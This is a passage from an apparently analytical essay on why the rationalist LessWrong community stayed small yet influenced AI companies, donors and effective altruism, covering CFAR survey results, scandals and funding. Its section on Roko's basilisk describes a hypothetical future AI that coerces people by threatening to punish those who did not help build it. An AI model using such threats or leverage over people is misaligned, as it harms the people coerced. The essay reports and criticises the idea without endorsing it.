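| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
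| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| How often people adopt a useful new technique | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with friendships | 0.11 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours of productive work | −0.10 | No |

Thirteen of the 24 measures in Keys's summary improved significantly, when about one would be expected to by chance. People felt better about their work and thought they approached it more sensibly, but they were not earning more a year later. A year may be too short for income to change, especially for people in their twenties, some of them students.

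The survey was a weak test of reasoning itself. In one question, Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is not married. Respondents had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. The tempting wrong answer is that nobody can tell without knowing whether Anne is married.

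Keys gave the puzzle to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that nobody would remember the answer from a first attempt. Before the workshop 34 percent got it right, and afterwards 43 percent did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the 2012 LessWrong census, 46 percent got it right, and few of those respondents could have attended a workshop. The other three tests of bias could not show an improvement, because the participants as a group did not show a significant bias to begin with.

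Without a control group, a study like this can show that people changed but not that the workshop changed them. Someone who signs up when life feels stuck will probably feel less stuck a year later anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Keys asked CFAR's staff, without saying why, whether people tended to arrive at a high or a low point in their lives. The staff's answers leaned slightly towards a high point, which would mean that the figures understate the benefit, but staff impressions are weak evidence.

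He also checked whether participants might simply have matured. If they had matured steadily, those who took the second survey after 15 months should have improved more than those who took it after six. They did not, so steady maturing is an unlikely explanation. The comparison does less to rule out regression to the mean, which could be complete within six months.

Missing responses probably also made the results look better than they were, since people who got little out of the workshop may have been less likely to return the second survey. If the people who didn't return it had not changed at all, the true effects would be 69 percent of those in the table, and the gain in satisfaction with work would fall from 0.36 to 0.25. Keys thought that was too pessimistic, because CFAR had pressed the people from two workshops until 88 percent answered, and the average effect among them was no smaller.

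The results were also self-reported. People who are taught at a workshop to plan for obstacles also learn that saying they do so is the right answer on a survey. Keys said he trusted the questions about planning and emotions less for this reason, and the two largest effects in the table come from those questions.

CFAR had better evidence in principle from a 2012 trial that assigned workshop places at random. After a workshop, people in the trial were less neurotic and more confident in their ability to solve problems. But only about 50 people took part, and CFAR didn't publish the full results at the time because its staff thought the trial was too small to be informative. Keys later called that decision a mistake. A member of an earlier comparison group said CFAR's silence about the data made them trust the 2015 study less.

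A trial large enough to settle the matter would be expensive. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 from final scores alone, CFAR would need about 250 people in each group. It would have to find 500 people who wanted to attend and make half of them wait a year. Comparing each person with their own earlier score would reduce that number, but probably not to 50. A reader later asked in *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* why CFAR did not report a standard measure of its results. Keys pointed to the 2015 study, which was apparently still the main evidence.

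Individual accounts are often more positive. One man who attended in 2013 wrote a year later that he used to forget appointments and leave important tasks until the last minute, but now hardly ever did either. According to the longtime member who blamed the science, workshop participants routinely said the main benefit was the company of other alumni. The survey does not support this well, since it found no significant rise in participants' satisfaction with their friendships or in the number of people they could turn to. The improvement may have been too small to detect, or new friends may have replaced old ones.

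The workshops can't have made much difference to the community's size. Few people attended, and the clearest improvements were in how attendees felt about their lives and work. Feeling better might persuade them to stay in the community, but a stranger would find it harder to notice than a higher income.

### Donors who kept quiet

Members who gain little individually might still achieve a lot together, and a successful group attracts people. In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* (20 March 2009), Yudkowsky argued that atheists, libertarians, programmers, science fiction fans and other people like his readers were bad at acting together.

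His main example was an appeal for donations that he had sent to several mailing lists. The original version of *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* omits the charity's name because LessWrong had temporarily banned discussion of AI, but the book version identifies it as his own institute. People immediately began posting reasons for not giving. Some questioned the charity's mission, and others suggested richer donors but did not offer to contact them. Meanwhile, donations were arriving, including one of $111.11 with an enthusiastic note. None of the donors posted on the lists, so each saw only arguments against giving.

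Public responses can make an appeal look less popular than it is. Suppose 1,000 people read an appeal, 30 give privately and six post objections. The donors outnumber the critics five to one, but everyone else sees six people against and nobody in favour. Psychologists call this mistake pluralistic ignorance. Yudkowsky pointed out that cults have the opposite version, in which members hide their doubts and each thinks the others are certain.

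He contrasted the appeal with the one at his childhood synagogue, where people called out their pledges from their seats and raised any objections at another time. He thought his readers enjoyed showing their intelligence by finding flaws, and were embarrassed to agree with a speaker or admit they cared strongly about something. An acquaintance with a rationalist cause used to ask why the Raelians, a religion based on flying saucers, could attract tens of thousands of members when the cause could not find a thousand helpers.

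*Why Our Kind Can’t Cooperate* also acknowledges that the critics might have been right about the charity. Yudkowsky wanted supporters to speak up as well, so that readers could see both sides, but he did not want to silence the critics. He also did not think rationalists should copy the Raelians, because for every flying saucer cult that becomes famous, a hundred may fail.

When volunteers re-read the essay years later, one commenter offered a different explanation for the small numbers. The commenter suggested that people who prefer to settle things by argument, even when it splits their group, will always be a minority. If so, learning to applaud would help rationalists get along but would not add many members.

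The comparison with the synagogue is also a little unfair, because its members knew one another, met regularly and used the building they were paying for. The people on the mailing lists were scattered strangers who would probably have given less even if every donor had spoken up.

LessWrong's design also reduced part of the problem. A reader who agrees with a post can upvote it without writing anything, and everyone can see the total. Members became less shy about giving, too. In the comments on *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011), one person reported emptying their "altruism chip jar" and donating $1,850. One donor doesn't prove that the culture had changed, and the title suggests that money was still slow to arrive. But fans later paid for the Russian edition of HPMOR and donors supported the campus in Berkeley, so by then members could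 clearly fund things together. They have done less to recruit together, and *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* helps explain why a volunteer might give up on a project after hearing only from its critics.

### Groups that stop growing

In 2015, Alexander suggested that the difficulty might have nothing to do with rationalists. His essay *A Cascade Of Dunbar Numbers* begins with an old hobby of his, an imaginary country called Shireroth that existed mostly as an online game. It had between ten and twenty active citizens for about fifteen years. The founders once paid for an advertising campaign that brought in thirty or forty people, but the newcomers could not work out what to do, and two months later the population was back to about a dozen. Alexander then took over recruitment and focused on mentors and guides for new citizens, who then stayed for perhaps three months instead of two.

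The Bay Area rationalists reminded Alexander of Shireroth. People who had enjoyed a small group in Missouri, Italy or Australia would move to California, expecting a community ten times the size to be ten times as good. But everyone there already had friends and projects. Yudkowsky and Salamon did not have time to get to know every new arrival, and some newcomers stayed on the edges. Alexander wrote that others were upset after a month because rationality had not yet turned them into Elon Musk.

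The anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared primates' brains with the size of their social groups, and estimated that people can keep up relationships with about 150 others. An acquaintance of Alexander's named Samo thought there were several such limits, at about 12, 150, 1,000 and 90,000 people. To pass each one, a group needs another layer of organization, such as smaller units that choose representatives to a larger body. Alexander guessed that the Bay Area community had about 150 people and was having trouble growing.

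Group size is limited partly because the number of relationships grows much faster than the number of people. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a group of 12 has 66 and a group of 150 has 11,175. A newcomer to the smaller group can learn who gets on with whom in a few weeks, but nobody can do that in the larger one.

Alexander was not sure he believed any of it. He noticed that he was looking for examples that fit, and remembered a university debating club that often drew twenty or thirty people. He also expected an online game, a company and a tribe to have different limits, because their members depend on one another to different degrees. Shireroth had tried creating provinces, but this did not seem to help. One reader pointed out that American army units have about 9, 42 and 150 soldiers, and only the last looks like one of Dunbar's numbers.

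Some readers did not see why a group should want to grow. One who had attended a recent meetup in Berkeley said it was too crowded and improved as people left.

Even if the limits are real, they apply to a single circle of people who know one another, and readers in another city can form their own. Alexander's readers now have meetup groups in about two hundred cities, and even a dozen regulars in each would make about 2,400 people. Crowding could therefore explain why the Bay Area community stopped growing, but it can limit the whole community only if people fail to start new groups elsewhere.

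### Did the Bay Area empty other groups?

Some members think that is what happened, because the people most likely to run a group were also the most likely to move to California. Alexander's account confirms that people moved there from small groups they liked, but it does not show what became of those groups.

The loss could be much larger than the number of people who move. Suppose twenty cities have meetups with twelve regulars each, including two organizers, and all the organizers move to Berkeley. Only 40 people have moved, and all of them are still in the community. But if nobody replaces them, the other 200 regulars lose their meetups, and anyone in those cities who discovers LessWrong the next year will have no local group to join.

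No published figures seem to show how often this happened. LessWrong's map of meetups is a poor guide, because by 2015 many local groups were announcing their meetings elsewhere. The groups Alexander's readers run today show that local groups can survive, but a list of them leaves out those that closed.

A count of closed groups leaves out the benefits of moving to the Bay Area. People living near one another could found organizations and hire each other, which they could not easily have done from twenty different cities. In the 2020s discussion about disappointing results, one member argued that rationalists are too thinly spread in most places to keep a group going, and that asking people to move is asking a lot. If so, many of the smaller groups might have failed even if nobody had moved away.

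### Fewer arrivals or more departures?

These explanations make different predictions about who stays away and who leaves. The table groups them by their effect on inflow and on the exit rate, and lists data that would help test each one.

| Explanation | Effect on inflow | Effect on exit rate | Useful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little practical benefit | Friends see no results worth copying | Disappointed members leave | Regular surveys of new members that continue after they leave |
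| Objections drown out support | Fewer recruitment projects survive | Volunteers give up | Appeals that show supporters to a random half of readers |
| Existing circles are full | Newcomers cannot make friends | Recent arrivals drift away | Attendance lists from groups of different sizes |
| Organizers move to the Bay Area | Readers elsewhere find no meetup | Members left behind lose touch | Dates when groups closed and organizers moved |

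Most of LessWrong's new users in 2019 had stopped returning within three months. That is too soon for most people to have tested whether rationality improves their careers, so disappointment with the results can't explain most of those early losses. It could better explain why established members leave.

Local groups probably affect how many members leave more than how many join. Most people find LessWrong by reading, so the site would keep getting new readers even if every meetup closed. But a reader who has made friends at a meetup has a reason to stay after finishing the essays. Someone could test this by comparing how many members were still taking part after two years in cities that lost an organizer and in similar cities that did not. The comparison would be fairest where the organizer left for an unrelated reason, such as a spouse's job, because organizers may also leave groups that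 are already failing.

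## How much did scandal and the charge of being a cult limit growth?

People who hear about LessWrong today may also hear that it is a cult, that it has ties to the far right, or that people linked to it have been involved in killings. Such reports could keep the community small by putting off newcomers or driving members away. They would have to do so year after year to have a lasting effect, since a community can recover from a single loss.

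Most of the scandals came after LessWrong's traffic peaked in early 2012. They could have slowed its recovery, but only the earliest controversies could have helped end its growth.

### Roko's basilisk

On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong user named Roko Mijic argued in a post that an otherwise benevolent future AI might commit itself to punishing everyone who knew about it and didn't help build it. The AI would do so much good that it would want to be built as soon as possible. It couldn't change the past, but if people expected the punishment, some of them would help out of fear.

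Roko drew on Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, in which two agents who understand each other's reasoning can cooperate without communicating. Roko argued that they could also make threats this way. If he was right, anyone who read the post was in danger, so people named the argument Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with a look.

Bensinger, who edited the Sequences ebook, later wrote that Roko meant his argument as a reason not to build such an AI. Yudkowsky called him an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for five years. He thought the argument failed because an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people, and because nobody today can know a future mind well enough for its threat to work. But Roko had mentioned someone having nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky worried that a different version might work.

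The ban made the post famous. In 2014 Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and the singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a music video the next year. Critics also had a fair objection to the ban, since LessWrong's users prided themselves on discussing disturbing ideas calmly.

LessWrong's traffic kept rising for about a year and a half after Yudkowsky deleted the post about Roko's basilisk, and had been falling for two years when Slate published its article about it. One respondent in the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* found the basilisk "silly and mildly off-putting" but thought the site too useful to give up. Another complained that the ridicule had stopped people from thinking about more plausible ideas of the same kind. Both were still interested enough to take the survey, so their views may not represent those of people who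 left.

### Neoreaction and The New York Times

Neoreaction is an internet movement that rejects democracy and equality, often in favour of monarchy or government run like a company. LessWrong attracted some of its followers in the early years, though Yudkowsky strongly rejected their views. In the 2016 survey, 28 of 3,060 respondents, or 0.9 percent, identified as neoreactionary. Some neoreactionaries may have avoided the survey or picked another label, but even five times as many would have been a small minority.

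Neoreactionaries could affect LessWrong's reputation even as a small minority. One newcomer first saw LessWrong on a map of neoreactionary websites and couldn't work out why it was there. Another user pointed out that neoreactionaries wrote in LessWrong's jargon, so outsiders could easily confuse the two groups. A sympathizer said that the neoreactionaries had left because LessWrong was a poor place to discuss anything politically incorrect. If so, LessWrong was still associated with neoreaction after many neoreactionaries had left.

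Sheon Han writes in *Rat Traps* (2024) that admitting to reading rationalist blogs can still feel like a "social misstep" among liberals and progressives. Han cites a survey of Scott Alexander's readers in which about 35 percent called themselves liberal, 30 percent social democratic and only 20 percent libertarian. But Han thinks people hesitate to endorse the community because some members take writers such as Nick Land, a philosopher associated with neoreaction, too seriously. Embarrassed readers are less likely to tell their friends about a site, and friends already brought in few of LessWrong's members.

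Alexander's dispute with The New York Times, over a reporter's plan to publish his full name, took these criticisms to a much larger audience. In a July 2020 New Yorker article about the dispute, Gideon Lewis-Kraus argued that rationalists had "given safe harbor to some genuinely egregious ideas", including scientific racism, although he explained that they thought it better to refute such ideas than to forbid them. The Times published its own article in February 2021, a few weeks after Alexander started his new blog.

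Three years later, Alexander's reader survey still drew far more people than LessWrong's census. He had been at the centre of the dispute, so if bad press were the main limit on growth, his audience should have suffered more than LessWrong's. His audience might have been larger without the dispute, though some people may have discovered him because of it.

### Misconduct, breakdowns and lost money

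In early 2023, reporters described accusations of sexual misconduct and mental health crises among rationalists and effective altruists in the Bay Area. Ellen Huet of Bloomberg Businessweek wrote that the movement "valorizes extremes", which can give people an excuse for destructive behaviour.

Ozy Brennan, a member of the community, examined some of the worst cases in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (August 2025), interviewing ten people who had been in or near groups on the community's edges. Brennan counted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, though some had apparently done no harm.

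One of the harmful groups was Leverage Research, an organization that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Members of some teams questioned one another about their minds for hours at a time. They began to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that might pass between people, and some came to take the occult literally. Researchers lived together and depended on Leverage for meals, friends and therapy, so leaving was hard. Other teams, such as one that developed a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal. Another harmful group was Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader has been accused of rape.

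These groups were small, but the damage could spread beyond them. Brennan found that members of groups with a bad name had to defend or apologize for their work at parties, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch with other rationalists. Some former rationalists, who call themselves postrationalists, came to see the whole community as dogmatic and cult-like. The scandals therefore probably led more people to leave, but nobody seems to have counted how many.

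Reports of sexual misconduct might have put off women in particular. The share of women in the census rose between 2009 and 2023, though it might have risen faster without the misconduct. The community would have been small even with as many women as men, but the reports may have put off some men too.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to effective altruism, and in 2024 The Guardian reported that FTX's bankruptcy administrators wanted Lightcone to return about $5 million. Some of the money had helped pay for Lighthaven, the Berkeley campus. The sum would have covered about 17 months of the campus's costs at the 2025 rate, so the claim seriously threatened the community's main meeting place.

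Any effect of scandal on LessWrong's readership is hard to find. Traffic doubled in the year to spring 2023, which included the collapse of FTX. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the collapse, and the new interest in AI could easily have hidden a loss of readers. Activity on many measures then fell between 2023 and 2024, but the effects of scandal can't be separated from those of fading excitement about chatbots using the published figures.

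### The Zizians

The most serious case is the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists named after Ziz LaSota, who used to read and comment on LessWrong. They fell out with the main rationalist organizations, which they accused of discriminating against transgender people, misusing donations and caring too little about animals. LessWrong and the organizers of rationalist meetups eventually banned the group over alleged aggressive behaviour.

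Newspapers reported widely on the Zizians in 2025, after a series of killings. The journalist Max Read wrote of at least six murders, Brennan wrote of six violent deaths, and other reports put the number of murders at four. The larger counts seem to include members of the group who died. In Vermont, for example, Ian Leslie's newsletter says that a Border Patrol agent and a Zizian both died in a gun battle.

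Brennan's interviewees thought the Zizians became violent because of an obscure version of decision theory in which one should always escalate when threatened. Isolation probably made this easier to believe. But a man accused of killing a witness seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so group pressure can't explain all of the violence. LaSota also wrote that she came to expect hostile AIs to torture her if she kept trying to save the world. Few LessWrong users took the basilisk seriously, but similar fears evidently affected at least one person deeply.

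The Zizians appalled most rationalists, as Leslie points out, but newspaper readers may have learned about the two groups at the same time. Even so, LessWrong had its highest traffic on record in 2025. Coverage of the killings may have sent some people to the site, but chatbots and public interest in AI are more likely reasons for most of the increase.

### The case against the community

Read claims that rationalism has been a breeding ground for cult-like groups. On this view, the danger comes from the ideas themselves. This is a stronger claim than saying that a few rationalists were violent or abusive, which would not show much about the rest.

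Brennan, although a member, supplies much of the evidence. Several interviewees thought the Sequences contained the raw material for a cult. The essays seem to promise an art of thinking that will solve readers' problems and give them a part in saving humanity. That appeals most to people whose lives are going badly, who also find it hardest to leave a harmful group. Rationalists admire people who act on their conclusions, even strange ones, and many distrust the usual experts. Someone who follows their example but can't judge the arguments may end up trusting a confident leader instead.

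The stakes make this worse. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction, it saves about 8,000 lives on average, counting only the eight billion people alive now. A friend's exhaustion or a broken promise can seem trivial in comparison. The arithmetic is correct, but the probability may be little more than a guess, and someone who wants to justify a project can always guess higher.

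By 2012, one member had argued that if LessWrong persuaded many people to support Friendly AI but did not make them more successful, it was probably teaching something other than rationality. Another replied that people often have confused goals, so correcting their reasoning can change what they want. A third had become more altruistic during a week at a house run by Yudkowsky's institute, just from being around altruistic people, though the effect mostly wore off afterwards. Most groups influence their members in this way, which makes it hard to tell teaching from recruitment.

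Some scholars think the community resembles a religion. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) gives the basilisk as an example of the "implicitly religious" thought experiments that emerged on LessWrong. An implicit religion is a commitment that takes a religious form without being an official faith. The basilisk is similar to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief risks infinite punishment while belief requires only a finite sacrifice. The singularity can likewise serve as a day of judgement, ending in either paradise or destruction. Anna Salamon, a founder of CFAR, told The New York Times that this all-or-nothing view already goes some way towards the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

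The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group the rationality community with six other movements under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority). They argue that these movements share members and ideals, and that the ideals go back to twentieth-century eugenics.

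The history partly supports the TESCREAL argument, since Yudkowsky and several early readers came from the Extropians mailing list. But a shared origin doesn't show that people agree today, and only about a fifth of respondents to the 2016 LessWrong survey called themselves effective altruists. The argument is also mainly about the movements' influence, and it doesn't explain why the rationality movement has so few members.

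### How members have replied

Yudkowsky discussed the danger of cults more than a year before LessWrong opened. *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (December 2007) begins with a report that Wikipedia's top administrators had become obsessed with banning their critics. Yudkowsky attributed this to people's natural tendency to favour their own group and admire its leaders too much, rather than to a hidden flaw in the idea of an encyclopedia. He argued that any group with an unusual goal will become more like a cult unless its members keep working against it, just as a house in summer stays cool only while the air conditioner is running. He added that calling the cause "rationality" does not prevent this.

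He also thought people should ask how cultish a group is, and in what ways, instead of whether it is a cult. This lets members admit to a fault without condemning the whole group. Science can be cultish too, for example when a journal favours a famous author, and reviewing papers without the authors' names is one way to reduce this.

One commenter suggested that a group devoted to rationality has an advantage, because it has publicly accepted a standard that critics can hold it to. Another replied that its members can redefine "rationality" to exclude whatever method the critic is using. Yudkowsky's argument that every cause tends to become a cult is also easy to misuse, because members can dismiss each scandal as ordinary human nature and never ask whether their own ideas made it more likely.

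One of Brennan's interviewees made a simpler defence, that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but their dysfunction is more interesting. Abuse and murder happen everywhere, but reporters write more about a murder motivated by an unusual philosophy. Testing this defence would require comparing the rate of harmful groups among rationalists with the rate among people of similar age and circumstances. Half a dozen harmful groups seems like a lot for a community with a few thousand committed members, but no comparable count seems to exist for other communities.

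Brennan did not think the whole community was a cult. They found that rationalist groups stayed healthier when they had practical work to do. At Benton House, an early shared home for rationalists, people learned to drive and program. Brennan advised readers to keep friends outside the community, to keep work separate from housing and therapy, and to distrust long chains of reasoning that end in hurting someone. Brennan also wanted the community to give newcomers more realistic expectations, including about their chances of finding a job in AI safety.

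Others have explained members' loyalty in less sinister terms. Han thought the community was turning into a fandom, whose bloggers copied Scott Alexander's style and wanted his approval. A fandom is less frightening than a cult but can still bore outsiders, and Han gradually lost interest in the blogs for that reason.

### "LessWrong cult"

Newcomers often encounter the charge of being a cult through a search engine. In March 2012, around the time of the traffic peak, a member warned that Google was suggesting "less wrong cult" to people who typed the site's name followed by "c". Years later, Sable reported in *LessWrong Cult* that it was the first suggestion after typing only the name in a private browser window. Sable worried about how this would look to someone who had just heard of the community from a friend or the Times article.

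Google's suggestion of "cult" to people searching for LessWrong does not show that many people think it is one. Someone who wants to check a group may search for its name and "cult", and Google then offers the phrase to others, who click on it out of curiosity. Members who keep checking whether the suggestion is still there may also reinforce it. One member blamed Yudkowsky's essays against cults for giving people the idea.

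But the site itself also gave the impression of a cult. The member who raised the issue in 2012 pointed to the "About" page, which told newcomers that some people considered the Sequences the most important work they had ever read. In the same discussion, someone who had found LessWrong a week earlier described a strong first impression of a cult. The impression had faded after some careful reading, but the newcomer expected many others to leave before making the effort.

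Effective altruism is also accused of being a cult. *Is EA a cult?* argues that the movement is not a cult in the extreme sense, but that outsiders who get that impression "are not crazy". The movement was also much closer to the FTX scandal than LessWrong was. Yet it has several times as many survey respondents as LessWrong, so a cult-like reputation and a financial scandal don't necessarily keep a movement that small.

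Suppose a bad reputation puts off one in four of the people who would otherwise join. Without it, inflow would be a third higher, and a community of 1,500 to 3,000 firm members would eventually grow to between 2,000 and 4,000, which is still small. If the reputation limited growth only by reducing inflow, it would have to put off nine in ten potential members to keep the community at a tenth of its possible size.

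LessWrong's record traffic in 2025 can't rule out the smaller effect. If one in four potential members were put off and 200 to 400 a year still became firm members, the site lost only about 70 to 130 new members a year. That loss would be undetectable among some three million users, most of whom were never going to join, and the census doesn't reach the people who were put off.

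## How did a small community come to influence AI companies, donors and public debate?

A company founder or donor can act on an idea from LessWrong without joining the community. A bad reputation may keep a student away from a meetup, but it matters less to someone reading an essay alone. The community's writers were also active in the 2000s, when few other people were arguing at length that machines might outthink humans. A rich or ambitious person who became curious about the subject then had a good chance of meeting Yudkowsky.

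### DeepMind and OpenAI

The best-documented case is DeepMind, an AI laboratory that started in London in 2010 and now belongs to Google. Its founders needed money when most investors thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was too remote to discuss. Alton reports in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky helped them meet their first funder, Peter Thiel. Thiel, a technology investor, had also given money to Yudkowsky's institute.

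In *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Hagey (2025) gives Yudkowsky a larger role, crediting him with shaping Thiel's early investments in AI and inspiring one of DeepMind's founders. Thiel later talked with Sam Altman about DeepMind's progress, and Hagey counts those conversations among the origins of OpenAI, which Altman now runs.

Altman has given Yudkowsky similar credit. In a post on 3 February 2023, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He added that Yudkowsky had interested many of "us" in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot reads the post as a retort, because Yudkowsky had been warning that companies like Altman's would get everyone killed. Altman may have exaggerated to annoy a critic,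 but his claim about DeepMind's funding agrees with the other accounts.

Yudkowsky was credited with speeding up the development of the machines he feared. Someone who accepts his claim that machines could become far more intelligent than people, but not that this would be a disaster by default, has a reason to build one. Even someone who accepts both claims may decide to build one before a less careful rival does.

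Members disagree about whether the result was good. One LessWrong user complained that, by his own standards, Yudkowsky had made the situation dramatically worse. Another replied that AGI might otherwise have come out of finance, or out of a big technology company that gave no thought to the danger. We can't test what would have happened otherwise, but Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 somewhat weakens the second user's argument, because it put DeepMind inside a big technology company anyway.

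### Leaders at four of five companies

In its 2024 fundraising appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure claimed that ideas from LessWrong had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI developers, which it listed as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI. It repeated the claim a year later and gave a short list of reasons. The table lists those reasons, along with any other evidence for them.

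| Company | Evidence offered | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Co-founder Shane Legg posted on LessWrong early and credits Yudkowsky for his work on AGI. Chief executive Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit. | Strong, and consistent with the story of the first funder |
| OpenAI | Co-founder Ilya Sutskever attended a CFAR workshop in 2015. LessWrong's ideas influenced early employees. | Strong, because Altman has said much the same |
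| xAI | Elon Musk has read some of LessWrong, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* influenced him. | Weaker, since much of the influence came through Bostrom |
| Anthropic | Many of its leaders read LessWrong or write for it. | Plausible, but the list names nobody |
| Meta | None | None |

Lightcone's claim is believable if "influenced" means that these people encountered the ideas and took them seriously. It is much harder to show that a company made a particular decision because of those ideas. People can attend a workshop without adopting its organizers' opinions, and Lightcone was asking for money when it made the claim.

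Access to AI company leaders sometimes achieved little. In early 2023 Altman let Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, comment on a draft of OpenAI's plans for AGI. The draft said OpenAI wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be widely shared. Soares welcomed sharing the benefits, but thought equal access to such a powerful system sounded like putting "a nuclear bomb in every household". OpenAI kept the goal of shared access in the published version.

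### Donors

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, has said that Yudkowsky's essays first got him worried about AI. He later invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, and he lent the money for the Berkeley hotel that became Lighthaven. In *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a Lightcone staff member describes the debt as about $16 million "or-a-hotel".

Members have also helped decide where other people's money goes. Lightcone and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives, built software that combines the recommendations of many evaluators who judge grant applications separately. Several funders have used it to distribute more than $100 million over five years, a substantial amount for a community of a few thousand. Lightcone guesses that the software improved the choice of grants at least modestly, though it is judging a system it helped design.

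Open Philanthropy, the largest institutional donor in the field, had a more distant relationship with LessWrong. Holden Karnofsky, who came to run it, had written the popular 2012 critique of Yudkowsky's institute. He had clearly studied the community's arguments before he funded work on AI risk, but he had rejected some of them, so the funding doesn't prove that LessWrong persuaded him.

Donors can support the community's main cause while keeping their distance from the community. Open Philanthropy funded Lightcone Infrastructure for years, but stopped when Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of its grants, left that area of funding. Lightcone says Open Philanthropy staff still thought its work was good value but could not recommend grants because of political and reputational concerns. Lightcone then turned to individual donors and had raised a little over $2.1 million of its $3 million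 goal by January 2025.

The next large donors may come from the AI companies. In late 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said he would not be surprised if Anthropic's employees were trying to give away over $5 billion a year by the end of 2026. He hoped to help direct the money, and much of his forecast depended on the company's shares being easy to sell.

### A place to learn and publish

Few companies or universities employed anyone to study AI alignment in the 2000s, so people who wanted to work on it learned from one another. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, even in 2017 a newcomer needed more than 200 hours to understand the field from public material, if it was possible at all. By 2020, a newcomer could get started by spending 20 to 30 hours on the best posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, wrote that the forum had improved the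 teaching material "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

Some of this work has reached university teaching. David Bau, a professor who studies the inner workings of AI models, sometimes introduces students to his subject with the "logit lens", a method that a pseudonymous writer first described on LessWrong. Students can learn it without reading anything about rationality. A language model processes text in many layers before it predicts the next word. The logit lens converts the state of an earlier layer into a prediction, so researchers can see how the prediction changes from layer to layer.

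Other people changed careers because of the site. One researcher gave LessWrong a good part of the credit for his move from academic mathematics to AI safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, first heard about AGI on the old LessWrong. As a philosophy student, he tried to discuss it with professors and other students, with limited success. He found that writing an academic paper about it took ten times as long as writing a post, and that replies took years instead of days.

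Such accounts don't show how common these careers are. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, suspected that one pessimistic LessWrong post from the spring of 2022 was the main reason most people entered alignment over the next year. He based this on occasional conversations with newcomers, and LessWrong readers would have been more likely to talk to him.

### Effective altruism

Effective altruism, which had university groups, career advisers and wealthy donors, gave LessWrong's ideas about AI a larger audience. LessWrong was an important source of recruits to the movement at first. The table shows the share of respondents to the movement's surveys who first heard of effective altruism on LessWrong.

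| Survey | First heard through LessWrong |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 31% |
| 2019 | 9.6% |
| 2020 | 8.2% |
| 2024 | 7.7% of men, 3.6% of women |

A later comparison that matched answer categories across years puts the 2014 share even higher, at 39.1 percent. In Rethink Priorities' survey for 2019, LessWrong was level with 80,000 Hours, the career advice group. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* put 80,000 Hours at 12.8 percent, and LessWrong had fallen behind it.

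A reader commenting on *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) asked whether LessWrong's share had fallen because it was recruiting fewer people or only because others were recruiting more. LessWrong had nothing comparable to the spending another reader cited in reply: at least $211 million by Open Philanthropy on building the part of the movement concerned with the long-term future, and $2.6 million by 80,000 Hours on marketing in 2022 alone.

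The number of respondents from LessWrong also fell, from about 205 in 2019 to about 157 in 2020, estimated by applying the percentages to the number of people who answered. But fewer people answered in 2020, and the number of responses to these surveys, as with LessWrong's censuses, depends on publicity. Some loss of recruits is still likely, because LessWrong had been quiet in the years when many of those respondents joined.

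LessWrong remained more useful to people who were already interested. The share of survey respondents who called it important in getting them involved in effective altruism fell from 44.1 percent in 2014 to around 20 percent in 2017, then stayed near that level. In 2024, 8.4 percent had first heard of effective altruism through Scott Alexander's blog, nearly double the share two years before. Part of the rise may be because he promoted the survey, since leaving out everyone who followed his link reduces the figure to 4.6 percent.

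People who arrived by other routes could still end up working on AI. 80,000 Hours now focuses on helping people prepare for AGI, so a student looking for an ethical career can learn about a problem that LessWrong popularized without encountering LessWrong. Some of these people, like some of Yudkowsky's early admirers, went to work on making AI more capable. One effective altruist has argued that 80,000 Hours is more responsible for this than any other organisation.

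### What people in the field say influenced them

Open Philanthropy asked about influence more directly in its surveys of people doing promising work on global catastrophes. In 2020, 217 respondents named what had most increased the good they expected to do, then rated 34 organisations, authors and meeting places.

The staff combined the results in several ways. One method, which Open Philanthropy describes in detail, turned each rating into points. For example, "helped me to have positive impact" was worth 3 and "slightly hindered my positive impact" was worth −1, so someone who chose both for the same influence gave it the average, 1 point. The staff then gave more weight to respondents whose work they expected to matter more.

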